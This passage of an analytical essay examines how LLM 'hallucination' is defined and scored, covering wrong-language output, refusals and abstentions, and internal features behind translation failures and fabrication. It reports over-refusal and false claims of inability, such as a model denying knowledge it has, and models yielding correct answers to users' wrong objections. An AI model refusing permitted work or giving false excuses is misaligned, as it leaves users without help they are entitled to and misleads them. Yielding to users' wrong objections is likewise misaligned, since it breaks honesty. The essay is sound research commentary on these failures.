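They label this as Chinese, but it also reads as correct Japanese. 小型武器, pronounced *kogata buki*, is a standard Japanese term for small arms, and the two languages use the same characters for year, month and day. The semicolon is more typical of Chinese, but the model could have copied it from the English. A full Japanese sentence is easy to recognize because it normally contains phonetic characters that Chinese doesn't use, but a heading made up of nouns and dates may contain none.

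The judging procedure made this kind of mistake likely. For the wrong-language category, the prompt showed the judges only the output, without the English source or the user's request for Japanese, and asked them to name its language. Wu and colleagues then compared the answer with the requested language. A judge could answer "unknown", but if it had to choose between Chinese and Japanese for this heading, it would be guessing.

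This procedure assumes that every text belongs to one language. But *hotel barato* means "cheap hotel" in both Spanish and Portuguese, and a user who wanted Portuguese would have no complaint. A better test would be whether the output is acceptable in the requested language.

The linguists could have corrected such errors, but five of them covered 11 target languages, so at least some must have handled more than one. Nobody has reported how many of the labels are doubtful. Wu and colleagues highlight confusions between pairs of languages in which the same short text can be correct in both, and the shortest texts had the highest hallucination rate. Either mislabeling or real confusion between similar languages would produce this pattern. Native speakers could settle the question by checking the short items in Japanese and Portuguese.

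If the output is good Japanese, the model did what the user asked, so a mislabeled heading doesn't make the output a hallucination, even a borderline one, under any of the three definitions.

### Correct answers in the wrong script

A model can also reply in a different language when nobody has asked for a translation. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant text before English questions. In most of their tests, this text was a sentence in Spanish, Hindi or Chinese telling the model that the text was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. This imitates what can happen when a user pastes text from a multilingual web page or a search tool returns a passage in another language.

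Five small models answered 500 trivia questions under each condition. A program counted an answer as correct if it matched one on an accepted list, and as an abstention if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know". All other responses counted toward what Marwah and colleagues call the hallucination proxy rate.

With the Hindi sentence, Llama-3.1-8B gave 291 of its 500 answers (58.2 percent) wholly or partly in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Its measured hallucination rate rose from 0.416 to 0.710, while its abstentions hardly changed. Marwah and colleagues read all 291 answers, 148 of which were to questions the model had got right without the Hindi sentence. They found that 120 of the 148 were still correct, such as "Colombia" written in Devanagari letters, and 28 were wrong.

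They removed the 120 correct answers from the hallucination count:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the program counted as hallucinations | 0.710 × 500 | 355 |
| Count without the correct answers in Devanagari | 355 − 120 | 235 |
| Adjusted hallucination rate | 235 ÷ 500 | 0.470 |

Without the Hindi sentence, the program counted 208 hallucinations. Adding the sentence increased the count by 147 in the raw figures and by 27 in the adjusted ones. The sentence did make the model's answers less accurate, but most of the apparent increase came from the scoring program's failure to recognize correct answers in another script.

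The subtraction is valid only if the program had marked all 120 answers wrong. This isn't certain, because Marwah and colleagues also report that 75.2 percent of the answers in Devanagari failed the match, which implies that about 72 passed. If all 72 were among the 120, only 48 answers should be subtracted, and the adjusted rate would be 307 out of 500, or 0.614.

The paper's other figures fit 0.470 better. Without the Hindi sentence, the model got 259 questions right. With the sentence, it answered 148 of those in Devanagari, leaving 111 in other scripts. The program marked 114 answers correct in that condition, about what we would expect if it had rejected every answer in Devanagari.

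The effect is also specific to one model and one language. No other model used Devanagari in more than 1.2 percent of its answers, and Llama-3.1-8B never switched to Chinese characters after the Chinese sentence. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models do this. The same scoring error can occur with models of any age in any test that relies on exact matches.

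The 120 answers aren't hallucinations under the false-claim definition, because the name of a country is equally correct in any alphabet. They are hallucinations under the broad definition if a question in English implies a request for an answer in English. Whether they qualify under the confident-error view again depends on what counts as correct. Marwah and colleagues use "hallucination" in both senses, since they call the pattern "script-switching hallucination" but exclude the 120 answers from their "semantic hallucination rate".

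A user who can't read Devanagari can't use a correct answer written in it, but hasn't come to believe anything false either. A translation tool would make the answer usable, but it wouldn't correct an answer that named the wrong country.

### Language confusion under its own name

Some researchers measure wrong-language output but call it language confusion rather than hallucination. The term covers replies entirely in the wrong language and replies that switch to another language partway through.

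Bansal and colleagues similarly treat output in the wrong language as a failure to translate, along with blank output, repetition and statements that the model can't do the task, and they discuss hallucinations separately. When they requested Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced Sorani, another Kurdish language that uses a different script. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini correctly produced Kurmanji. An aid agency that knew this could switch models. Reporting that GPT-5.4 has a very high hallucination rate in Kurmanji would be much less useful, because it would suggest that the model invented content.

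*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often leading models mixed scripts by mistake. It used translation tasks chosen to provoke the problem and counted a response as confused if it contained even one character from an unintended script.

| Model | Translation score (BLEU) | Responses with stray Latin letters | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters |
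|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.77 | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.11 | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 10.66 | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.11 | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 15.43 | 5.07% | 2.27% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had by far the most language confusion but a better BLEU score than GPT-5-Chat, so a model can keep to the right script without matching the reference well. A single rate for all translation failures would not show this difference.

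Even this simple measure requires judgment, because some mixing is correct. A Korean text may properly contain "Python" or "iPhone", and a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches. Zhang and colleagues note that rule-based detectors have trouble telling these cases from mistakes. They also found that at points where the smaller model Qwen3-8B might switch languages, a continuation in the correct language was among its three most probable choices 99.29 percent of the time. This suggests that the model often identifies the language the user wanted but makes an error while generating the text. If so, many of these errors wouldn't fit Hao and colleagues' formal definition of intent hallucination.

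Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, show how much the result depends on the unit of measurement. They asked Llama 3 8B for summaries in eight languages and measured confusion as the share of tokens (the fragments from which a model builds text) in the wrong script, the share of lines in the wrong language, and the share of whole responses in the wrong language. The table shows some of their results for two kinds of prompt. Both were meant to produce a summary in the target language, but only one named that language.

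| Target language | Did the prompt name the language? | Tokens | Lines | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | No | 0.24% | 47.14% | 40.6% |
| French | Yes | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| Hindi | No | 86.18% | 99.05% | 98.50% |
| Hindi | Yes | 1.67% | 8.59% | 0.40% |
| Korean | No | 85.46% | 99.60% | 99.63% |
| Korean | Yes | 16.72% | 30.79% | 27.27% |

The first row looks contradictory because the token measure identifies languages by their characters. English and French use the same alphabet, so the measure can't detect when a response that should be in French is in English. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' measure can't detect a Chinese reply to a request for Japanese, because it puts Chinese and Japanese characters in one group.

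In the fourth row, where the prompt named Hindi, the line measure gave a rate more than 20 times the rate for whole responses. A mostly Hindi summary with one line in English raises the line rate but may not affect the whole-response rate. Neither rate is wrong, but readers would get very different impressions of the model depending on which one they saw.

Naming the language made an even bigger difference. Ukarapol and colleagues wrote one kind of prompt in the target language without specifying the language of the reply. With that prompt, Llama 3 8B failed to summarize in Hindi 98.50 percent of the time, compared with 0.40 percent when the prompt named Hindi. The model is from 2024, and a current one would probably have much lower failure rates. Anyone using the broad definition still has to decide whether writing to a model in Hindi is itself an instruction to reply in Hindi. If it is,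 nearly every response to the prompt that didn't name Hindi was a hallucination, even if the summary was accurate. If only stated requirements count, replying in another language doesn't make any of those responses a hallucination.

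## Refusals, abstentions and empty answers

When a model declines a task or returns nothing, there may be no statement to check. A summary in English can still be checked, even if the user asked for one in Hindi. A refusal is a response that declines the task for any reason. An abstention is a refusal given because the model lacks the knowledge to answer or has low confidence in its answer.

### Different outputs under one name

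Researchers have put at least five kinds of output under the heading of refusal:

- Declining on policy grounds: a user asks how to get into a neighbor's email account, and the model says it won't help with that.
- Admitting ignorance: a user asks for the exact heating value of coal coke, and the model says it isn't certain without checking a reliable table.
- Falsely claiming to be unable: a user asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur of command in April 1951. The model says it has no information about this, but correctly names President Truman when the user asks again.
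- Returning nothing: a user asks for a translation and gets a blank response.
- Repeating the source: a user asks for a Chinese translation of an English sentence and gets the English sentence back.

Wu and colleagues give repeating the source as their example of a refusal to translate. This is an odd example, because a model that copies a sentence hasn't declined anything. It may have misinterpreted the request or treated the text as needing no translation. Their own explanation is that models sometimes fail to start translating, which is different from refusing to.

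A blank response is just as hard to interpret, because the software may have failed or a reasoning model may have reached its output limit before giving an answer.

### When declining is the right response

Researchers disagree more sharply about refusals than about wrong-language output, because a response that fails one test can get full marks on another. Wu and colleagues apply the broad definition in a way that counts "I can't do that" as a hallucination when a user asks for a translation of an ordinary sentence. In FaithQA's tasks with a missing article, declining is the ideal response. Designers of knowledge tests also want to encourage models to decline instead of guessing.

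Some of this conflict disappears when we consider the model's instructions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the factual test that Artificial Analysis runs. The prompt tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know the answer, since that is better than getting it wrong. A model that replies "I don't know" has therefore followed its instructions, so the reply isn't a hallucination even under the broad definition. If the prompt had contained only the question, a strict grader could have counted the same reply as a failure to do what the user asked.

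*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the term in nearly the opposite way from Wu and colleagues. It says a model hallucinates if it answers when it should have abstained, and it counts a correct abstention toward accuracy. One of its tests uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The researchers supplied no evidence with the questions and treated abstention as the only correct response, so even a true answer from memory counted as a hallucination, and a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have scored 100 percent. They say the test measures whether models abstain when they should, not how well they do on TruthfulQA, but someone who saw only the "hallucination rate" could easily misinterpret it.

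In a separate evaluation of 50 questions in the same paper, an instruction to abstain when appropriate reduced the hallucination rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to zero. It also made them decline 10 percent of the questions they should have answered, which a hallucination rate that counts only unwarranted answers doesn't measure.

How much credit an abstention deserves also depends on the task. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, it argued that a model should never make up factual information, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. "I don't know" is more valuable for factual questions, because someone who receives an invented date can't test it that way.

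### How AA-Omniscience counts refusals

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer, and models must answer from memory. An LLM judge labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers refusals, blank responses, admissions of ignorance and requests for more context, so a policy refusal gets the same label as "I don't know".

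The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that remain after removing the correct ones. The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
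|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |

It is easy to misread these figures as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and the two figures together show roughly what a model did. Let c be the number of correct answers per 100 questions and i the number of incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, so

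c − i = 48 and i = 0.50 × (100 − c).

Solving these gives about 65 correct answers and 17 incorrect, with the other 17 or so partially correct or not attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, and the same calculation gives it about 59 correct answers, 5 incorrect, and 37 partially correct or not attempted. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

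A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet Artificial Analysis ranked it second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The rate covers only the questions that a model didn't get right, so the set of questions differs between models. A model with more knowledge is left with harder questions, and it may be less able to identify those as ones it can't answer. Lucky guesses don't raise the rate, because they count as correct answers.

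The judge can mark an answer incorrect even when nothing in it is invented. One example in its instructions asks for a software version in the form x.y.z, and the reference answer is 1.5.0. The instructions describe "1.5" as "correct but incomplete" but still mark it incorrect, so an answer in the wrong format can count as a hallucination. In another example, a model replies that it isn't aware who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the instructions treat the reply as not attempted.

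A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. The highest refusal rate among those models was only 58 percent, but on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the very small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. It presumably declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and those would have been most of the test.

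*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how much abstention can affect the hallucination rates of two models with similar knowledge. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 38.80 percent of responses matched the description of the thing in question. Llama hallucinated in 30.00 percent of its responses and Gemma in 58.67 percent. The remaining responses were abstentions, about 31 percent for Llama and 3 percent for Gemma.

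### HalluLens and false refusals

None of these rates measures whether a model declined questions it could have answered. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tried to measure this directly. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. If an answer agrees with the training data but is now out of date, they call it a factual error rather than a hallucination. They don't count refusals as hallucinations either, so they count needless refusals separately.

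PreciseWikiQA, one of Bang and colleagues' tests, consists of 5,000 short questions. A language model writes new ones from Wikipedia pages for each evaluation, so developers can't train their models on the answers. An LLM judge first decides whether a response declines to answer because of ignorance, lack of access or uncertainty. If it doesn't, the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Bang and colleagues count every refusal as a false refusal because they assume the models were trained on Wikipedia.

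The table gives results for four of the 13 models. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | False refusal rate | Hallucination rate among attempted answers | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77% | 26.84% | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.03% | 37.30% | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.01% | 50.19% | 39.8 | 40.1 |
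| GPT-4o | 4.13% | 45.15% | 52.6 | 43.3 |

The models are from 2024, so the figures don't show how often current models refuse, but they do show why the separate count is useful. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models, but it declined more than half of the questions. GPT-4o gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, but also 21 more correct ones per 100 questions.

The term "false refusal" probably overstates the problem, because a model may have trained on a page and still be unable to recall its contents. Per 100 questions, Llama 3.3 70B refused 32 fewer than Llama 3.1 70B and gave about 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones. If the older model would have done about as well on those questions, only about three in ten of its extra refusals withheld a correct answer, and the rest prevented a wrong one. This is a rough estimate because the models had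 different training, but it suggests that many "false" refusals were sensible.

*HalluLens* also includes a test in which refusing is correct. Bang and colleagues made up things with plausible names, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse, and asked models about them. A model passes if it responds that it can't find any such store, and has hallucinated if it describes the store's collection of novels.

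### Whether a refusal was justified

A grader can sometimes tell that a refusal was justified without knowing the model's abilities. Nobody can summarize an article that the user forgot to attach, or accurately describe a bookstore that doesn't exist. Policy refusals don't depend on ability either, so a grader has to judge them by whether the request was harmful and whether the policy was reasonable.

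Whether a model was justified in answering "I don't know" or "I can't" depends on what it could have done. The obvious test is to ask again, which could be done with the rewordings that Kim and colleagues use to classify wrong answers. If one of them produced the correct answer, the model evidently had some access to it. But that doesn't make the original refusal a mistake, because the model may have had only a small chance of being right.

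The larger the penalty for an error, the higher a model's chance of being right must be before it should answer. The threshold is 50 percent under AA-Omniscience's net score. Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty in a future version, which would lower the threshold to about 33 percent. A model with a 40 percent chance of being right should decline under the current rule but answer under the proposed one. To judge whether a refusal was justified, even a grader with complete knowledge of the model's abilities would need to know how bad a wrong answer would be for the user.

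### Over-refusal without the word "hallucination"

Needless refusal also has its own name, over-refusal. The term often refers to declining a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the model treats the question as one about violence. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures over-refusal on knowledge questions and calls it "unnecessary abstention" rather than hallucination. The benchmark divides its questions into those a model should answer and those on which it should abstain, and tracks policy refusals separately.

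| Model | Abstained when it should have | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 35.99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.49% | 5.65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 93.90% | 3.58% |

A test with only unanswerable questions would rank Qwen3-8B first, although the model also declined more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B had 67.13 percent of its outputs classed as policy refusals. AA-Omniscience would group these with admissions of ignorance, so a developer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether to improve the model's knowledge or its safety training.

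*Know2Guess* classifies abstentions as unnecessary based on the type of question, so it has the same difficulty as *HalluLens*. Qwen3.5-9B abstained on few of the questions it was supposed to answer, but it answered only 48.33 percent of them correctly. Most of its other responses were wrong answers, and for some of those questions abstaining would have been better, even though it would have counted as unnecessary.

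### Whether an unjustified refusal is a hallucination

The best argument for counting unjustified refusals is that the user doesn't get what they asked for. If a model can translate a medical leaflet but refuses to, the patient is no better informed than if the translation had been gibberish. A false excuse, such as the one about MacArthur, makes this worse because it adds an untrue statement and may persuade the user to give up.

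Some over-refusals also fit Hao and colleagues' formal definition of intent hallucination. If a model misreads the question about the frozen program as one about violence, it is responding to a request the user never made. That is a more specific fault than failing to help, and it would be reasonable to group it with the invented articles in FaithQA.

The best argument against counting refusals as hallucinations is that a refusal doesn't mislead anyone about the subject of the question. A user who asks for a date and gets "I don't know" has no new false belief about the date, and knows to look elsewhere. A refusal can also be useful. *KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which the model tells the user how to find reliable information.

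Counting refusals as hallucinations would also encourage guessing, since a guess could never score worse than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues criticize accuracy scores for the same reason. Counting only unjustified refusals would avoid this in principle, but graders would have to know which refusals were unjustified, and neither *HalluLens* nor *Know2Guess* offers a reliable way to tell.

I am more convinced by the case against counting a plain refusal or a blank response as a hallucination. These responses do fail the user, but so does any other failure, and that is a reason to record that the model failed the task. A false excuse does contain a claim, so I would count it as a hallucination if the model could reliably have done the task.

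## Whether instruction failures and fabrications share a cause and a cure

Even if a blank response misleads nobody, grouping it with invented facts under one name would help developers if instruction failures and fabrications arose in the same way, or if one remedy reduced both. Researchers have rarely studied both in one experiment, so most of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies of what happens inside a model when it fails.

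### Features that start a translation

The most detailed evidence on instruction failures comes from *Finding the Translation Switch*, in which Wu and colleagues looked for the part of a model that starts a translation. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model from 2024.

This model represents each token at each layer as a list of 2,304 numbers, called the hidden state. A single number is seldom easy to interpret, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list into a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries, almost all zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. These entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Researchers can set a feature to zero or increase it and see how the model's output changes.

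Wu and colleagues searched for translation features in three stages:

1. They gave the model 98 English sentences to translate into Chinese. They kept each feature that was active in at least 60 percent of cases at the end of the source sentence, at the name of the target language or at the end of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates.
2. They forced each candidate to a high value and recorded how the rebuilt hidden state changed.
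3. They kept the features whose effects pointed in nearly the same direction, with an alignment score above 0.95 out of 1. This left 45.

The last stage can only compare features with one another, though they present it as a check that a feature has a stable effect across contexts. This is because, by their own formula, forcing a feature moves the hidden state along the same line in every sentence. Changing the 45 features gives better evidence that they matter.

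When Wu and colleagues set the most consistent features in layer 25 to zero, the hallucination rate for English to Chinese translation rose by 47.99 percentage points, from 19.15 percent to about 67 percent. (The text gives the increase as "47.99%", but the figure it describes shows absolute changes.) Removing features with low consistency scores made little difference.

They also doubled the activation of a single feature in layer 12:

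| Translation from English into | Hallucination rate before | Hallucination rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.15% | 10.42% |
| Japanese | 30.76% | 17.89% |
| Russian | 29.46% | 16.37% |
| Arabic | 42.48% | 29.47% |

Wu and colleagues found the feature using only Chinese translations, so it probably has to do with translating in general. Turning it up also made the model more likely to write a label such as "Translation:", with the rate for Arabic rising from 46.4 to 77.1 percent. In their examples, the unaltered model replies to the English text as if it were a message, expands on its topic or continues it. With the feature turned up, the model translates the text.

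#### Fine-tuning on ordinary translations

Changing features while a model runs is too slow for everyday use, so Wu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning (further training on examples). They compared several ways of choosing examples from 100,000 English sentences with Chinese translations. Their own method chose high-quality examples on which the translation features were least active, on the theory that the model had trouble recognizing these as translation tasks.

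| Model | Examples used | Before | Random choice | Highest quality | Wu and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 20,000 | 19.15% | 3.62% | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| LLaMA 1B | 20,000 | 32.24% | 4.62% | 4.21% | 2.39% |
| Gemma 9B | 50,000 | 12.50% | 4.21% | 4.97% | 0.60% |
| LLaMA 8B | 50,000 | 10.00% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

For the smallest Gemma model, random examples removed 81 percent of the hallucinations. The new method also selects for quality, so the fairest comparison is with the highest-quality examples. It lowered the hallucination rate by 1.2 points more than those examples did.

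For the two larger models, Wu and colleagues chose examples using the features they had found in the 2B Gemma model. This worked for the larger Gemma but not for LLaMA 8B, and they conclude that the mechanism doesn't carry over between model families. This is weak evidence, because random examples had already brought LLaMA's rate down to 0.20 percent. On a test set of about 900 sentences, the methods would differ by one or two translations.

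#### What the judge could detect

These results suggest that many of the "hallucinations" were failures to begin translating. The model could already translate, and a small intervention or some ordinary training made it translate much more reliably.

But Wu and colleagues report only one combined rate, so we can't tell which kinds of failure went away. Their appendix gives four prompts for the LLM judge, covering whether the translation is unrelated to the source, whether it leaves text untranslated, whether it repeats itself, and which language it is in. None is specifically about refusals or empty output, although their definition includes both. Under the first prompt, the judge is also supposed to pass a translation that keeps the source's meaning, even imperfectly. A good translation with one invented detail, such as where the speaker bought a television box, would probably pass.

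The quality scores are another sign that the hallucination rate combines different kinds of failure. Turning up the layer 12 feature lowered the Chinese hallucination rate by 8.7 points and raised COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 4.4. Removing the layer 25 features raised the hallucination rate by 48 points but lowered COMET by only 8.5. If both interventions had affected the same mixture of failures, we would expect the second to lower COMET much more.

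### Features that recognize a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already used the same collection of sparse autoencoders to study invented facts in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and on a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", but not on "Yellow Submarine".

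These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature had a smaller, opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but with this feature turned up it invented an answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

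Later work suggests that such interventions mostly affect how a response opens. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed the hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B in directions associated with refusal. Most of the confidently wrong answers then opened like refusals, but only about a third became refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Making the model start with the same words produced the same proportion. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction seems to control whether the model attempts an answer, not the knowledge stored in it. Kazei reports that Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the role of known-name features in Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, which suggests that these features aren't unique to very small models.

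Wu and colleagues report no comparable test in which the model had to begin its output with "Translation:". If requiring that opening worked as well as turning up the feature, the feature may do little more than produce the label.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and declining before the model writes anything. Let z<sub>c</sub> be the model's score for the likeliest first token of an answer, and z<sub>a</sub> its score for the likeliest first token of an admission of ignorance. The margin between them is

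Δ = z<sub>c</sub> − z<sub>a</sub>.

If the margin Δ is zero or more, it favors answering. Across ten models, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6 percent of the time. The margin tended to be lower for questions with no answer, so the models contained some information about when to decline. But on 27 percent of those questions, the margin still favored answering.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a small share of the model's components, typically about 5 percent. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. The researchers therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. When they trained a small classifier to decide from these components whether to answer, needless abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. They studied only hallucinated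 answers to unanswerable questions, so their account doesn't cover ordinary factual errors.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence of a common cause. Gemma can translate into Chinese but sometimes starts chatting instead, and it can often detect that a name is unfamiliar but sometimes answers anyway. In both cases, the model is able to respond suitably but begins a different kind of response. Nguyen and colleagues removed the necessary information from the passages accompanying some of their questions. These questions are much like the requests with a missing article in the FaithQA benchmark. A model that invents an answer to one of them both fabricates something and misjudges what the task requires.

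### Where the resemblance ends

The remedies have opposite effects. Turning up the translation feature makes a model do the task, while turning up the unknown-name feature makes it decline. Declining prevents a fabrication but doesn't supply the missing fact. If refusals also count as hallucinations, as they do in Wu and colleagues' study, the second remedy may only replace one kind of hallucination with another.

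Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, give a reason to expect this conflict. They found that fewer than 0.1 percent of neurons in six models were enough to predict wrong answers to trivia questions. A classifier using only these neurons was right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for one using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues then turned the neurons up and down. Turning them up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon a correct answer when a user wrongly disputed it, and help with harmful requests, a pattern they call over-compliance. On this account, a model fabricates because it complies too readily with what users ask for, which is nearly the reverse of ignoring an instruction. However, none of their four tests covered failures such as using the wrong language or format.

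One of the four tests gave models passages containing misleading claims, such as false statements about Marie Curie, and counted answers based on those passages as over-compliance. But such answers are faithful to the user's text, so turning these neurons down could make a model's answers truer but less faithful.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, come closest to comparing the two kinds of failure directly. They studied output format and invented facts in the same small Gemma model. When they asked for data in JSON, a standard data format, the model always put extra formatting marks around it. They could predict whether the marks would appear from a single direction in the model's hidden state, and pushing along that direction removed the marks every time.

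Invented facts were harder to control. The model's internal states perfectly separated real names from invented ones such as "Norlandia", but the direction that separated them was about 83 degrees from the one that produced refusals. Pushing the states along the separating direction reduced fabrication only from about 70 to 40 percent. A direction between the two did better on a harder set of questions, about invented events and institutions with plausible names. It raised the refusal rate on these from 13 to 60 percent, and the model needlessly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

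This is suggestive, but the formatting marks are a poor proxy for an ignored instruction. The model left them out every time the prompt explicitly said to, so Galeone and colleagues had changed a default style rather than corrected a failure to follow instructions. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the angle, because a format detector built from the model's internal activity was also nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction.

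### Whether fabrications have one cause

Fabrications themselves may not share a single cause. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained neuron-based hallucination detectors in six subject areas and tested each one in the others. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.783 within the same area and 0.563 across areas. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons.

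Their definition of hallucination may partly explain the result. They labeled any wrong answer a hallucination, even on tasks such as judging the tone of financial news, making moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. Misjudging the tone of a sentence is quite different from inventing a birthplace. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested only question answering, and its detectors did work on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. A detector trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than the detector trained on biomedical questions. The two results are compatible if errors of factual recall share a signal that other wrong answers lack.

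Even among factual errors, a remedy for one kind doesn't always work on another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides factual hallucinations into one group in which the model's internal states are similar and another in which they vary widely. A model trained to refuse on 1,000 examples from the first group refused only 28 percent of the time on the second. Training on the second group itself raised that rate only to 33 percent. Cossio holds that different types of hallucination often need different methods of detection and correction.

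### Training for instructions and training for faithfulness

Training can also improve one kind of faithfulness while reducing another. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a LLaMA-7B model to base its answers on supplied passages, then trained it on general instructions. After the second step, its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

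The prompts in the faithfulness tests included an explicit instruction not to add new information, so training that improved the model's general ability to follow instructions made it worse at following this one.

The reverse also happened when the team trained Vicuna-7B, which could already follow instructions, on tasks based on supplied passages. Its instruction-following score fell by 37.9 percent. Shorter answers explain part of the drop, but the score still fell by 22.0 percent on a sample of answers whose length hardly changed.

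The conflict can be avoided. The team mixed both kinds of training data, had the model write several responses to each prompt, and trained it further on the ones that scored best overall. With 8,000 of these examples, faithfulness improved by up to 18.8 percent over mixing alone, and instruction following held steady. These are 2023 models, and developers' methods have changed a great deal since, but the experiment is a good reason to measure the two abilities separately. The broad definition counts both failures as faithfulness hallucination, so a combined rate could stay the same while one ability improved and the other got worse.

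### One detector for eleven kinds of error

A shared name might still be useful if one tool could detect both kinds of failure, but research on detectors gives limited reason to expect this. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several families of detectors on one Llama model and found that none did best on every benchmark. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection methods, considers only output that makes checkable statements, which excludes a bare refusal.

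Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, built a detector that covers both families. They divide hallucinations into 11 categories, seven for faithfulness and four for factuality. Two of the seven concern instructions. In a task-type inconsistency, the model does a different task, such as removing duplicates from a list of numbers when the user wanted their sum. In a task-requirement inconsistency, it does the right task but misses a condition such as length or tone. (*HalluScan* (2026) instead makes instruction hallucination a third family beside the other two.)

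To create training data, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert one error into a correct response and then check that the error fitted its category. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on about 90,000 examples, including some correct responses, to identify the type of error, mark where it occurs and write a correction. The test set has 2,248 responses, half of them correct.

The largest detector distinguished hallucinations from correct responses 89.10 percent of the time, compared with 63.08 percent for GPT-4o. The table gives its F1 score for each category. F1 combines the share of cases that the detector found with the share of its labels that were right, and a perfect score is 100.

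| What the output departs from | Kind of error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Wrong type of task | 63.06 |
| The instruction | Unmet requirement | 47.12 |
| The supplied text | Contradiction | 71.43 |
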